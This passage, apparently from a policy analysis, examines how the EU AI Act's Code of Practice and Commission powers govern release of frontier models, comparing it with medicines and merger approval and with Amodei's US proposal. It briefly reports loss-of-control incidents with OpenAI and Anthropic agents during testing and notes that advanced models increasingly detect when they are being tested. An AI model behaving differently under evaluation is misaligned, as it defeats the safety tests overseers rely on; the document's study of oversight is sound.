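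The Office may first hold a structured dialogue about the company's internal tests and safeguards. The Commission then requests access to the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure and allows the Commission to ask for the model's parameters, its source code, the servers it runs on and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do.

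Industry objected to this when the Commission published a draft in March 2026. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes a complaint from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, that employees' access differs from company to company and that a developer could not contest the terms before complying. The final regulation requires the access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, but still refers to employees' access.

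The company can comment on the experts the Commission appoints but cannot reject them. To judge the experts' independence, the Commission considers their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. That may rule out some of the best-qualified people, since specialists in biological tests of AI models often work for developers.

The evaluation ends in September. Automated tests suggest that better prompts would raise the novices' success rate by about 5 points. On that estimate, the model belongs in a tier for which the company's Framework calls for identity checks and thoroughly tested filters, and the model has neither. The Commission can therefore cite the company's own Framework, which is a stronger argument than the 5 points alone.

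Meanwhile, the company has sent its six-monthly update of the Model Report, again using an allowance of 2 points. That might have been an honest mistake in March, but the company has since seen its own records and the Office's questions, so it will find it harder to argue that it took care in making the same choice again.

#### Commitments or a request

In October the Office opens a structured dialogue under Article 93. The company offers to introduce the identity checks within a month, add the filters, and pay for a new external test. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies offer remedies to end an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the law.

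Under such a settlement, the company avoids a finding against it, and the public gets the safeguards without waiting for a court. But nobody decides whether an allowance of 2 points was acceptable, and the next developer can use the same allowance.

It is also unclear what happens if the company breaks its commitments. Article 101, which covers models, does not list this among the grounds for a fine, while the new Article 75c, which covers AI systems, expressly does. For models, the implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen closed proceedings if a company breaks binding commitments, and the Commission could then try to fine the company for the original infringement. But if there was no infringement, as with an honest mistake, breaking a commitment might carry no direct penalty.

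If the company offers nothing, the Commission can request the same safeguards under point (b). Article 94 gives model developers the procedural rights that other companies have under EU product law. The Commission must state its reasons and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure.

In October the model has been on sale for seven months. None of the steps so far has interrupted this:

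| Step | What the Commission needs | Is the model on sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Nothing | Yes |
| Information request | A need for the information to assess compliance | Yes |
| Evaluation | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Yes |
| Binding commitments | An offer of mitigation from the company | Yes, with the promised safeguards |
| Requested mitigation | An evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern | Yes, with new safeguards if the company complies |
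| Requested restriction, withdrawal or recall | A measure that is necessary and appropriate | Partly or not at all, if the company complies |
| Interim measure | Urgency and an apparent infringement | No, if the Commission orders it off the market and the company obeys |
| Fine | An intentional or negligent failure | Yes, unless another measure applies |

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems. If the terms mean the same for models, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches customers who already have the model. A company can do both for a model on its own servers, but a recall order would achieve little for a model that people have downloaded.

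### Fines and court review

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies whether the developer infringed the Act, failed to answer an information request properly, denied access for an evaluation or did not carry out a measure under Article 93.

In May 2026 Christoph gave a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for fines for withholding information or denying access. Article 101 contains no such figure, and the amending regulation did not add one. The lower ceiling probably comes from Article 99(5), which concerns misleading information about AI systems. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, so a 1% ceiling would be around €3 billion. Some companies might prefer to hide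 a bad test result if the maximum fine for hiding it were a third of the maximum for releasing a dangerous model.

If the invented signatory has a turnover of €2 billion, the ceiling is €60 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the ceiling is the fixed €15 million.

The Commission can fine a developer only for acting intentionally or negligently, which affects the three kinds of disagreement differently. A developer that ignored a clear rule in its own Framework was at least negligent. If its criteria were too lenient, a fine largely depends on whether a careful developer would have known that, and published guidance from the Office would make this easier to show. A developer that took proper care but reached the wrong conclusion cannot be fined for the release. But if it then refuses to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, the refusal is intentional, and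 the Commission can fine the developer for it.

Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, up from 14 in the March draft, and may write up to 50 pages plus annexes. It also receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers and experts whom the company has named to the Commission can see most of the other documents.

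The Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the fine. It must also take account of commitments the developer made in a code of practice. Presumably this is meant to favour signatories, but the text does not make this explicit. Signing may count against a company that then breaks its commitments.

A fine does not end the dispute if the company would rather pay than change the model. For AI systems, the Commission can now impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company obeys. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting amounts but lists only fines among the Commission's powers. The Commission could probably fine a company again for continuing to refuse, but it would have to issue new findings and let the company reply.

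The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. An information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. The Commission can therefore wait for better evidence. If a model causes harm in 2029, the Commission can still examine whether the developer's safety margin was negligent in 2027.

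The company can challenge a fine before the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. For other decisions, such as an order to keep a model off the market, the courts can only check whether the decision is lawful. A court would probably also hear a challenge to a request under Article 93, because ignoring one can lead to a fine.

Going to court does not automatically suspend the decision, so a model that was ordered off the market stays off unless a judge suspends the order. If the signatory is challenging only a fine, its model stays on sale.

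### Whether the Office can act before a release

When the Commission's powers took effect, some news reports said they covered unreleased models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, expanding oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, an article on the technology site Techstrong.ai, also mentions access for evaluation before deployment.

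Article 92 refers to the model "concerned" without specifying a point in time, and it does not require a developer to submit a model for evaluation and wait for the result. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Commission executive vice-president Virkkunen said that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary", but that statement did not mention release.

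It is less clear whether the Commission could evaluate an unreleased model on its own initiative, but several provisions suggest that it could. A developer must notify the Commission, often long before release, of a model that will cross the computing threshold, and the risks in Article 55 include those that stem from development. These provisions would have less purpose if the Office could not act until the model was released.

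Other provisions support the opposite reading. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts pre-release research, testing and development from the entire Act. The amending regulation left both rules unchanged. The Article 2(8) exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials of AI systems, which are quite different from a laboratory test that goes wrong.

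*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, lawyers argued that the research exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach. If they are right, the Office cannot demand a safety evaluation of a model that exists only inside the company. But if the model is an update to one already on the market, the Commission could argue that the exemption ended when the first version went on sale, because it treats everything built from the same large pre-training run as one model.

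#### Interim measures

The strongest basis for stopping a release is in the implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under Article 5(3), the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including preventing a model "from being made available on the market". It needs two things:

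- urgency, because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects;
- a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that on a first look at the evidence the developer appears to have broken the Act.

PPC Land described this in March as a power to pull a model off the market before a formal finding. That is clearly correct for models already on sale, because "making available" includes continued supply. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to identify a rule that the developer has already broken. Failing to notify the Commission of the model would count, but a developer that has done so and is about to release the model with too small a safety margin may not yet have broken any rule.

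A developer could also dispute the Commission's power to issue orders. Article 93 provides for requests, but the Commission gave itself the power to issue orders in an implementing act, which may fill in the details of a law but not add to its essential content. The Commission could cite the *Camera Care* case of 1980, in which the Court of Justice held that it could order interim measures in competition cases although the regulation of the time did not mention them. The developer could cite the *Ford* case of 1984, in which the Court annulled an interim measure that went beyond what the Commission could order in its final decision. Proceedings under Article 101 of the AI Act end in a fine and not in a ban, so an interim ban might be open to the same objection. The Commission would probably reply that Article 93 lets it request a restriction, but a court might distinguish a request from an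 order.

Even if such an order is lawful, the Commission will seldom know enough to issue one before the release. The Framework can arrive just a week beforehand, and the Model Report comes with the release or after it. The Commission would need an early warning, perhaps from an employee who reports that the company plans to release a model its own tests placed in an unacceptable tier.

With such a warning, the Commission could prepare an order in advance and issue it on the day of release, once there was an actual infringement. This would come close to stopping the release of a model that runs on the company's servers, but if the model could be downloaded, an order issued even a few hours after release could be too late.

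### How much weight the developer's judgement carries

The Act does not require the Commission to defer to a developer's view of its models' risks. Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate those risks, and point (b) of Article 93 depends only on whether the evaluation raised a serious concern. Any deference comes from the Code, which lets signatories write their own criteria, and from the Commission's promise to focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code.

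This should protect some judgements more than others. A signatory deserves no special trust on whether it applied its own rule, because that is a question of fact. Whether 2 or 5 points better reflects its past errors is a technical question that the Office can test. Whether a tier should begin at 30% or 15% is a judgement about acceptable risk. The signatory can argue that the Commission endorsed a Code that leaves this choice to signatories, so the Office will probably accept any level that does not defeat the Code's purpose.

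The Commission therefore has good reason to argue about facts where it can. In the invented case, it showed that the model was probably in a tier the company itself had defined, so it never had to argue that 30% was too high.

If the Commission challenged the level, the courts might support it more than developers expect. EU judges usually leave complex technical assessments to the Commission, provided that its evidence is accurate, complete and able to support its conclusion. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), about a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, the Court of First Instance held that the EU institutions may decide what level of risk is unacceptable for society, and that they may act before the science is certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk.

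*Pfizer* is an imperfect precedent, because the EU institutions had an explicit power to withdraw the antibiotic's authorisation, and AI models have no authorisation to withdraw. A developer would also stress that the Commission must prove an infringement before it can impose a fine. Both points matter less for a request under point (b), which requires a substantiated concern but not an infringement. So evidence that is too weak for a fine could still be enough for a request to add safeguards.

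### Disputes so far

No dispute has become public over a signatory's finding that a model's risks are acceptable. The closest case involves OpenAI and Anthropic agents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes it as an EU investigation. It concerns how the companies contained their models during testing and whether the Act applies to that testing. The Commission has not publicly claimed that either company was wrong to make such a finding.

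So far, the Commission is known only to have sent the two companies requests for information. It can use all its powers under Articles 91 to 93 before it formally opens proceedings, so a press report of an "investigation" does not necessarily mean that a company faces a possible fine. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October on loss-of-control incidents and how well people can still monitor models. The page does not mention a qualified alert. If the Panel issued one, the Office would have a clear ground for its first evaluation.

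In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission opened it under the Digital Services Act. Because the case falls under a different law from the AI Act, it will not settle what Article 55 requires of a model developer.

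A disagreement about a safety margin could also have begun and ended without outsiders noticing. The amended Act requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on commitments and non-compliance for AI systems, including the companies' names. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 and the implementing regulation contain no such duty for models. If a signatory widened its margin or added a filter after a call with the Office, the public would learn of it only if the signatory or the Office disclosed it.

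## Whether the procedure is a gate or self-certification

A gate is a step that a developer must pass before release, whoever controls it. Self-certification is a procedure in which the maker of a product declares that the product meets the requirements. A procedure can be both, since a company that stops its own releases whenever they fail its own rules has a gate and also certifies itself. Five questions therefore say more about a release procedure than either label:

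- Who writes the standard?
- Who applies it to the product?
- Must the check come before release?
- What does it mean if the authority does not answer?
- If doubt remains, who bears the consequences?

EU law answers these questions very differently depending on the product.

### Four EU procedures for comparison

Most high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will go through internal control once the rules for them apply. Under Article 43 and Annex VI of the AI Act, the developer checks its own quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The developer does not need anyone's approval, but it must keep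 the documentation available to the authorities for ten years.

The developer also decides whether its system is high-risk, which can be difficult. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

A notified body, an independent testing organisation authorised by a member state, takes part in fewer cases. Under the AI Act, developers need one mainly for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, if they have not fully applied a harmonised standard. Under Annex VII, the body can demand further tests, and it must run its own if the developer's tests do not satisfy it. The developer cannot sell the system without the body's certificate. If the body refuses, it must give detailed reasons, and the developer can appeal. However, the developer normally chooses and pays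 the body.

Regulation (EC) No 726/2004 forbids the sale of many medicines, including new cancer drugs and medicines made by biotechnology, without an EU authorisation. A committee of the European Medicines Agency has 210 days to give its opinion, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions, and the Commission then decides. The Commission must refuse if the company has not sufficiently demonstrated the medicine's quality, safety or efficacy. It can grant a conditional authorisation on less complete data if patients have no good alternative, but the company must then finish the studies.

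Under the Merger Regulation, (EC) No 139/2004, companies may not complete a large merger until the Commission has cleared it. The Commission has 25 working days for a first decision and normally 90 more if it opens an in-depth investigation. If it misses a deadline, the merger counts as cleared. To prohibit a merger, the Commission must show that the merger would significantly impede effective competition. In *CK Telecoms* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the Commission need only show that this is more likely than not. Companies that complete a merger before clearance risk a fine of up to 10% of their turnover.

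The answers for all five procedures are:

| | The Code | Internal control | Notified body | Medicines | Mergers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The signatory, within the Code's limits | Legislature and standards bodies | Legislature and standards bodies | Legislature, with agency guidelines | Legislature, with Commission guidelines |
| Who applies it? | The signatory | The developer | The notified body | The Agency and the Commission | The Commission |
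| Must the check come first? | The company's own check must | The company's own check must | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What does silence mean? | Nothing; the model may already be on sale | Nothing; nobody asked the authority | No certificate, so no sale | No authorisation, so no sale | Clearance, once the deadline has passed |
| What happens in case of doubt? | The company should hold back, but a released model stays on sale until the Commission acts | The system stays on sale until an authority acts | No certificate | Refusal | Clearance |

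The Code gives a signatory more freedom over the standard than ordinary self-certification does, because the signatory measures its model against tiers it wrote itself rather than requirements written by the legislature. The difference is smaller in practice, since Article 9 of the Act also lets the developer of a high-risk system judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, without setting a level. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the technical standard on accuracy offers metrics and methods but no minimum score for selling a system.

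On the other hand, the AI Office learns much more than an authority does under internal control. A signatory sends the Office its Model Report without being asked, whereas the technical documentation for a high-risk system normally stays with the developer until an authority requests it.

Merger control treats silence most like the Code does, since under both, companies may eventually go ahead if the Commission says nothing. But merging companies must wait first, so silence means that the Commission had at least five weeks to object. Under the Code, the Office might not start reading until the day the company starts selling.

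Before release, the Code's safety margin and commitment not to proceed mean that a signatory in serious doubt should hold the model back, much as the Commission must refuse a medicine that its maker has not shown to be safe. After release, the Commission has to build a case while the model stays on sale. The strict pre-release rule therefore protects the public only if the company admits that there is doubt.

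### The case for self-certification

A signatory writes the acceptance criteria, decides whether its model meets them, and releases the model, all without needing any authority's agreement. Gardhouse and colleagues see the Code as part of the AI Act's reliance on industry self-regulation, because much of what a developer has to do depends on its own assessment of what is "suitable and necessary". They accept that this flexibility may help the rules adapt, but expect it to lead to differing interpretations and make enforcement harder.

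"Self-certification" may even be too generous a term. When a manufacturer certifies a toy, it declares that the toy meets a standard that competitors and customers can look up. A signatory declares that its model meets criteria that the public knows only in summary and that may be quite different from another signatory's.

That makes the finding less useful to customers. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that buyers who cannot tell careful developers from those that only claim to be will discount everybody's claims equally. A company that spends more on safety then earns little for it. They also point out that a company that documents its weaknesses gives regulators and competitors a "roadmap", which it could avoid by saying little.

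Model Reports are confidential, so the AI Office sees the roadmap in them but competitors do not. A signatory that candidly reports a 2-point distance from the next tier will probably face more questions than one that used a more optimistic allowance and reports 8 points. This gives signatories an incentive to use optimistic allowances, which the Office can counter only if it closely examines reports of wide margins as well as narrow ones.

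*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* reports that scholars have also called the Act's rules on systemic risk "risk theatre", meaning that the duties could look like strong control while leaving it uncertain which risks count. The criticism fits the choice of acceptance criteria better than the rest of the Code, which prescribes testing, outside evaluators and reporting in some detail.

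EU law relies on self-certification for many toys and machines. It suits products with well-understood dangers and settled standards, where a single failure does limited harm. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon meets none of these conditions.

### The case for a gate

A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must not release the model, even if the launch date is close or the benefits are large. In this sense the procedure is a gate, although the signatory itself judges whether the risk is acceptable.

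The duty to give reasons makes the gate harder to ignore. Even with the 15-day extension, a signatory must send its reasons for proceeding at the time of release, so it cannot wait to see whether the model causes harm before justifying its decision. If the company ignored a bad test result, the written justification could later help the Commission show negligence, whether it mentions the result or omits it.

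Outside testers produce findings that the company does not control. The testers cannot stop a release, but a manager who overrides their findings knows that people outside the company have seen them. The manager also has to consider the legal risk, because the Commission can fine a company or ask it to withdraw a model.

Company-run procedures do sometimes stop a release, as OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and alignment. The company also waits 14 days after training each model before letting it do research on improving future models. Anthropic described both measures as voluntary.

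A company can also remove a gate it built voluntarily. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The Code makes such changes harder because a signatory cannot loosen its criteria without telling the AI Office, and remains bound by the Code's commitment not to proceed whatever its other policies say. This is the clearest difference between the Code and a private safety policy.

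### An internal gate under public supervision

Treating the procedure as an internal gate under later public supervision reconciles the two cases. The company decides whether to release a model, and the Commission can afterwards examine the decision and impose consequences. This describes the Code better than either label alone, but it does not show that the arrangement works.

Value added tax works similarly. A company calculates and pays what it owes, and the tax office may check the figures years later. The threat of an audit keeps most companies reasonably honest because the tax office can find mistakes in the records, act before the company disappears, charge a penalty, and collect the missing money with interest. Supervising model releases requires equivalents of all four.

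Detection is the easiest to provide, at least for breaches of a signatory's own rules. Employees may know about poor testing, or about doubts that never reached the Model Report. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, relay a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. These opinions about unreleased models aren't evidence of a breach, but they suggest that a regulator with good contacts inside companies could learn a lot.

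The sanction also has to be credible. The Commission can fine the invented signatory at most €60 million. Suppose its safeguards need two more months of work, and releasing the model now would earn it an extra €20 million. A purely profit-driven company would wait only if the chance of the maximum fine was higher than one in three (20/60). If it expected a fine of €20 million, it would gain nothing financially by waiting, even if the fine were certain.

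Companies also fear lawsuits, lost customers and restrictions on their models, and many of their employees care about safety for its own sake. But supervision matters most when a company is tempted to release a model despite these concerns, and so far the Commission has not fined any developer under these rules.

The procedure's slow pace is a more serious problem. In the hypothetical dispute over a safety margin, the model had been on sale for seven months before the Commission could request safeguards. That is much longer than the 75 days between OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

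An AI Office decision that comes after a model's release can still influence the developer's next release. Developers submit a new Model Report every few months and know that the Office remembers the last one. If the Office explains in December why the safety margin for a September model was too small, the developer has a good reason to use a larger one in January. This may be the best argument for supervision after release, though it depends on the September model not causing a disaster in the meantime.

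The last condition is that someone can undo or at least contain the harm. The tax office can recover unpaid tax, but no authority can reverse a pandemic. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh) compares definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and finds that potentially irreversible harm is one of the features they emphasise. Supervision after the fact is therefore weakest against some of the risks that the Code exists to control.

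How well the arrangement works probably depends on the risk. If a model gives some users manipulative advice, the developer can correct the model and the damage may stay limited. For a model that could help a novice make a weapon, most of the protection has to come from the developer's decision before release.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. They then lose control of the model's copies and safeguards.

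Publishing the model's weights would change the result for the invented signatory. In the version of the example where its model reached the biological tier, 31% of novices succeeded without safeguards and 3% with them. If the company published the weights, anyone able to remove the safeguards could restore the 31% success rate, so the company would have to show that 31%, rather than 3%, was acceptable.

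In the version where the model scored 28%, just below the tier, it would reach the tier after a year if better prompts and tools raised the novices' success rate by 1 point every six months. A company that runs the model on its own servers could discover this in a regular reassessment and add filters. If it had published the weights, it could only stop offering them for download. The safety margin for a published model must therefore cover improvements for as long as people are likely to use it, and nobody knows how to estimate those improvements that far ahead.

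Under the Code, the acceptance determination covers publishing a model's weights, and the AI Office gets no additional time to object. The procedure is the same as for a model that its developer can switch off, even though a wrong decision to publish cannot be undone.

Published weights also have considerable benefits. Outside researchers can study the model without asking the developer, and a hospital can use it without sending patients' data to another company. Customers depend less on a few large suppliers.

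A legislator could require a waiting period only for publishing a model's weights. A developer would send the AI Office its Model Report 25 working days before publication, and could proceed if the Office did not respond. In the meantime, it could sell access to the model through its own servers. Such a rule would resemble merger control and would not affect most releases. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) likewise treats training a model, publishing its weights and providing access through the developer's servers as steps that a government could control separately.

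An EU rule of this kind would have limited reach. If a developer published its weights in the United States or China, people in Europe could get copies within hours, and an attacker elsewhere could use the model against Europe. The rule would also miss models below the 10^25-operation threshold, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customise.

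### Arguments about prior approval

Under prior approval, a company may not release a model until an authority has agreed. In their study of US law, Mark and Scher describe three existing systems that could serve as templates. The US aviation regulator approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its production. The medicines regulator follows a drug from laboratory work through clinical trials and monitors it after approval. A nuclear plant needs one permit for construction and another for operation.

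*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes introducing regulatory authorisation gradually. Developers would first share their own safety results with the government, and independent bodies would later test the models as well. Eventually, regulators would use these tests to decide whether to authorise a release, and could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. The Code is roughly midway through this process, with independent tests in many cases but no authorisation.

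#### Expertise and delay

An authority that approves models has to understand them, and the AI Office has trouble hiring people who do. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for technical staff:

| Employer | Annual base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, senior roles | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, senior roles | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
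| Leading AI companies in Europe, senior roles | $241,000 to $422,000, sometimes much more |

They add that it is unclear how the Office will get the computing power it needs for its tests, whereas the UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit, compared with the 40 who worked on AI safety in 2026.

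The shortage also weakens supervision after release, so it is partly an argument for hiring more people under either system. But a supervisor can concentrate on the most worrying models, while an approving authority has to decide every application. An overloaded authority would either keep harmless models waiting or approve dangerous ones without examining them properly. Fees could help, as at the European Medicines Agency, which gets most of its budget from the companies whose products it assesses.

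How long an approval procedure delays a release depends heavily on its design. If OpenAI had applied for approval on 3 September 2026, the day it released GPT-6 Astra, the merger timetable would have required a first decision by 8 October. The medicines timetable would have given the experts until 1 April 2027 to deliver an opinion, and longer if they had questions. By then, GPT-6.2 Astra would have been ready for four and a half months.

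In 2024, Belfield expected the burden on industry to be low because only a few companies could train the most advanced models, and each would do so only once or twice a year. Releases are now much more frequent, and many are improved versions of an earlier model. An approval system would need a quick way to handle these updates, or companies might keep an older, less safe version on the market to avoid a new application.

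Waiting can also reduce safety. Companies that use a model to find flaws in their own software would get it later, while attackers might already have a similar one from a country without an approval system. Mark and Scher consider approval a sound policy but warn that administrative procedures may be too slow for AI.

Some of the delay is intentional, however, because an authority could use those weeks to find a serious mistake while it is still easy to correct. It would not find every mistake. Papakonstantinou and colleagues stress that a test before release captures a model at a single moment, and that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Approval would therefore have to supplement later supervision rather than replace it.

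#### Capture, competition and legal certainty

Regulatory capture means that an authority comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. An authority that approves models could be an attractive target for capture because each decision is worth so much to the applicant. It might also hesitate to act against a model it had approved, since that would mean admitting a mistake. Under the Code, the AI Office does not approve releases, so it does not have this reason to defend them.

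But companies also have influence when they write their own criteria, without having to capture a regulator. Gardhouse and colleagues mention concerns that several leading US developers had privileged access near the end of the drafting and disproportionate influence on the Code's final text. A published approval standard that courts can review may be harder to influence than private conversations.

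Approval has fixed costs, which burden small companies more than large ones. A threshold can solve much of this problem. If only models trained with more than 10^25 operations need approval, most start-ups will never apply, and those that do will already have spent a great deal on computing power. But a smaller developer that crosses the threshold would still compete with companies that have whole departments for dealing with regulators.

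Developers might welcome the legal certainty of prior authorisation. A company that sells an authorised medicine knows that its release was lawful, whereas a signatory that hears nothing from the AI Office may be fined years later for a safety margin that nobody questioned at the time.

This advantage depends on clear criteria. A law that let an authority refuse any model with "unacceptable" risk, without defining the term, would only make the present uncertainty arise earlier. Sudden interventions make planning even harder for companies. In the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026), Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two US policy analysts, criticise an escalation of government intervention after an Anthropic model was taken down in June. Their objection supports limiting governments' powers, but also using a defined procedure rather than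 improvised pressure.

On balance, the arguments favour a short waiting period over a full licence for most models. The AI Office would have a chance to object, and the developer would know what silence means. A waiting period would also demand much less of an understaffed authority than approving every release. The case for a licence is stronger for the few models whose release could cause irreversible harm, provided the authority has the staff to judge them.

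### Amodei's proposal for the United States

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for US legislation that would go well beyond the Code. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause in AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, but argues that developers need to slow down enough to build the technology safely. The proposal has five elements:

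1. Developers assess the risks whenever they begin training an advanced model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test advanced models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, for instance through a waiting period before a much stronger model may help develop the next. VandeHei and Allen give 60 to 90 days.
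5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The second element includes a power that would let the government stop the release, training or internal use of a model that presented an unacceptable risk to the public. Stanton quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow a "well-defined administrative process", to avoid arbitrary or secret judgements.

On the five questions, the plan is closer to merger control than to the authorisation of medicines. An outside body would apply the standard before release. The government would have the power to block dangerous models, but there would be no rule that every model needs a licence, so the developer could presumably go ahead if doubt remained after the tests. Congress would have to decide what happens if the government gives no answer in time, because the description of the testing requirement leaves this open.

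Amodei's plan differs most from the Code in giving an authority power over training and internal use. Under the Code, a signatory must determine that the risks of internal use are acceptable, but it doesn't have to send the AI Office a Model Report until the model reaches the market. Amodei's plan would let the authority intervene months earlier, when there is less evidence about what the model can do but nobody outside the company has access to it yet.

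In June, Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency legislation, which Anthropic had supported, were not enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government should be able to block or deter the release of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but also warned against heavy-handed powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this position with a proposal OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator could not block a release. OpenAI's proposal resembled the Code in this respect.

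Stanton also quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. Anthropic, which has signed the Code and operates an internal gate, therefore agrees that such gates are not sufficient. The argument also applies in Europe, since a developer can refuse to sign the Code or withdraw from it.

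David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large laboratories with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, while the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. His point about fixed costs is fair, but his objection about small models is weaker because the proposal concerns the most advanced models and a threshold could exempt the rest. That objection would hold if the law also covered every company that adapts a large model for its own purposes.

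Others distrust Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied in September to the first part of Amodei's essay. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that slow everyone down. This is a good reason to let somebody else write the standard, but it does not show that outside testing is a bad idea. The November plan partly answers Karpf's question about who should set the pace, because the government could block a model.

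Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic, but this is hardly true of the other large developers. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that week that there was no way forward without regulation. They did not necessarily endorse Amodei's version.

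Congress had not passed such a law by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override a veto was possible but unlikely.
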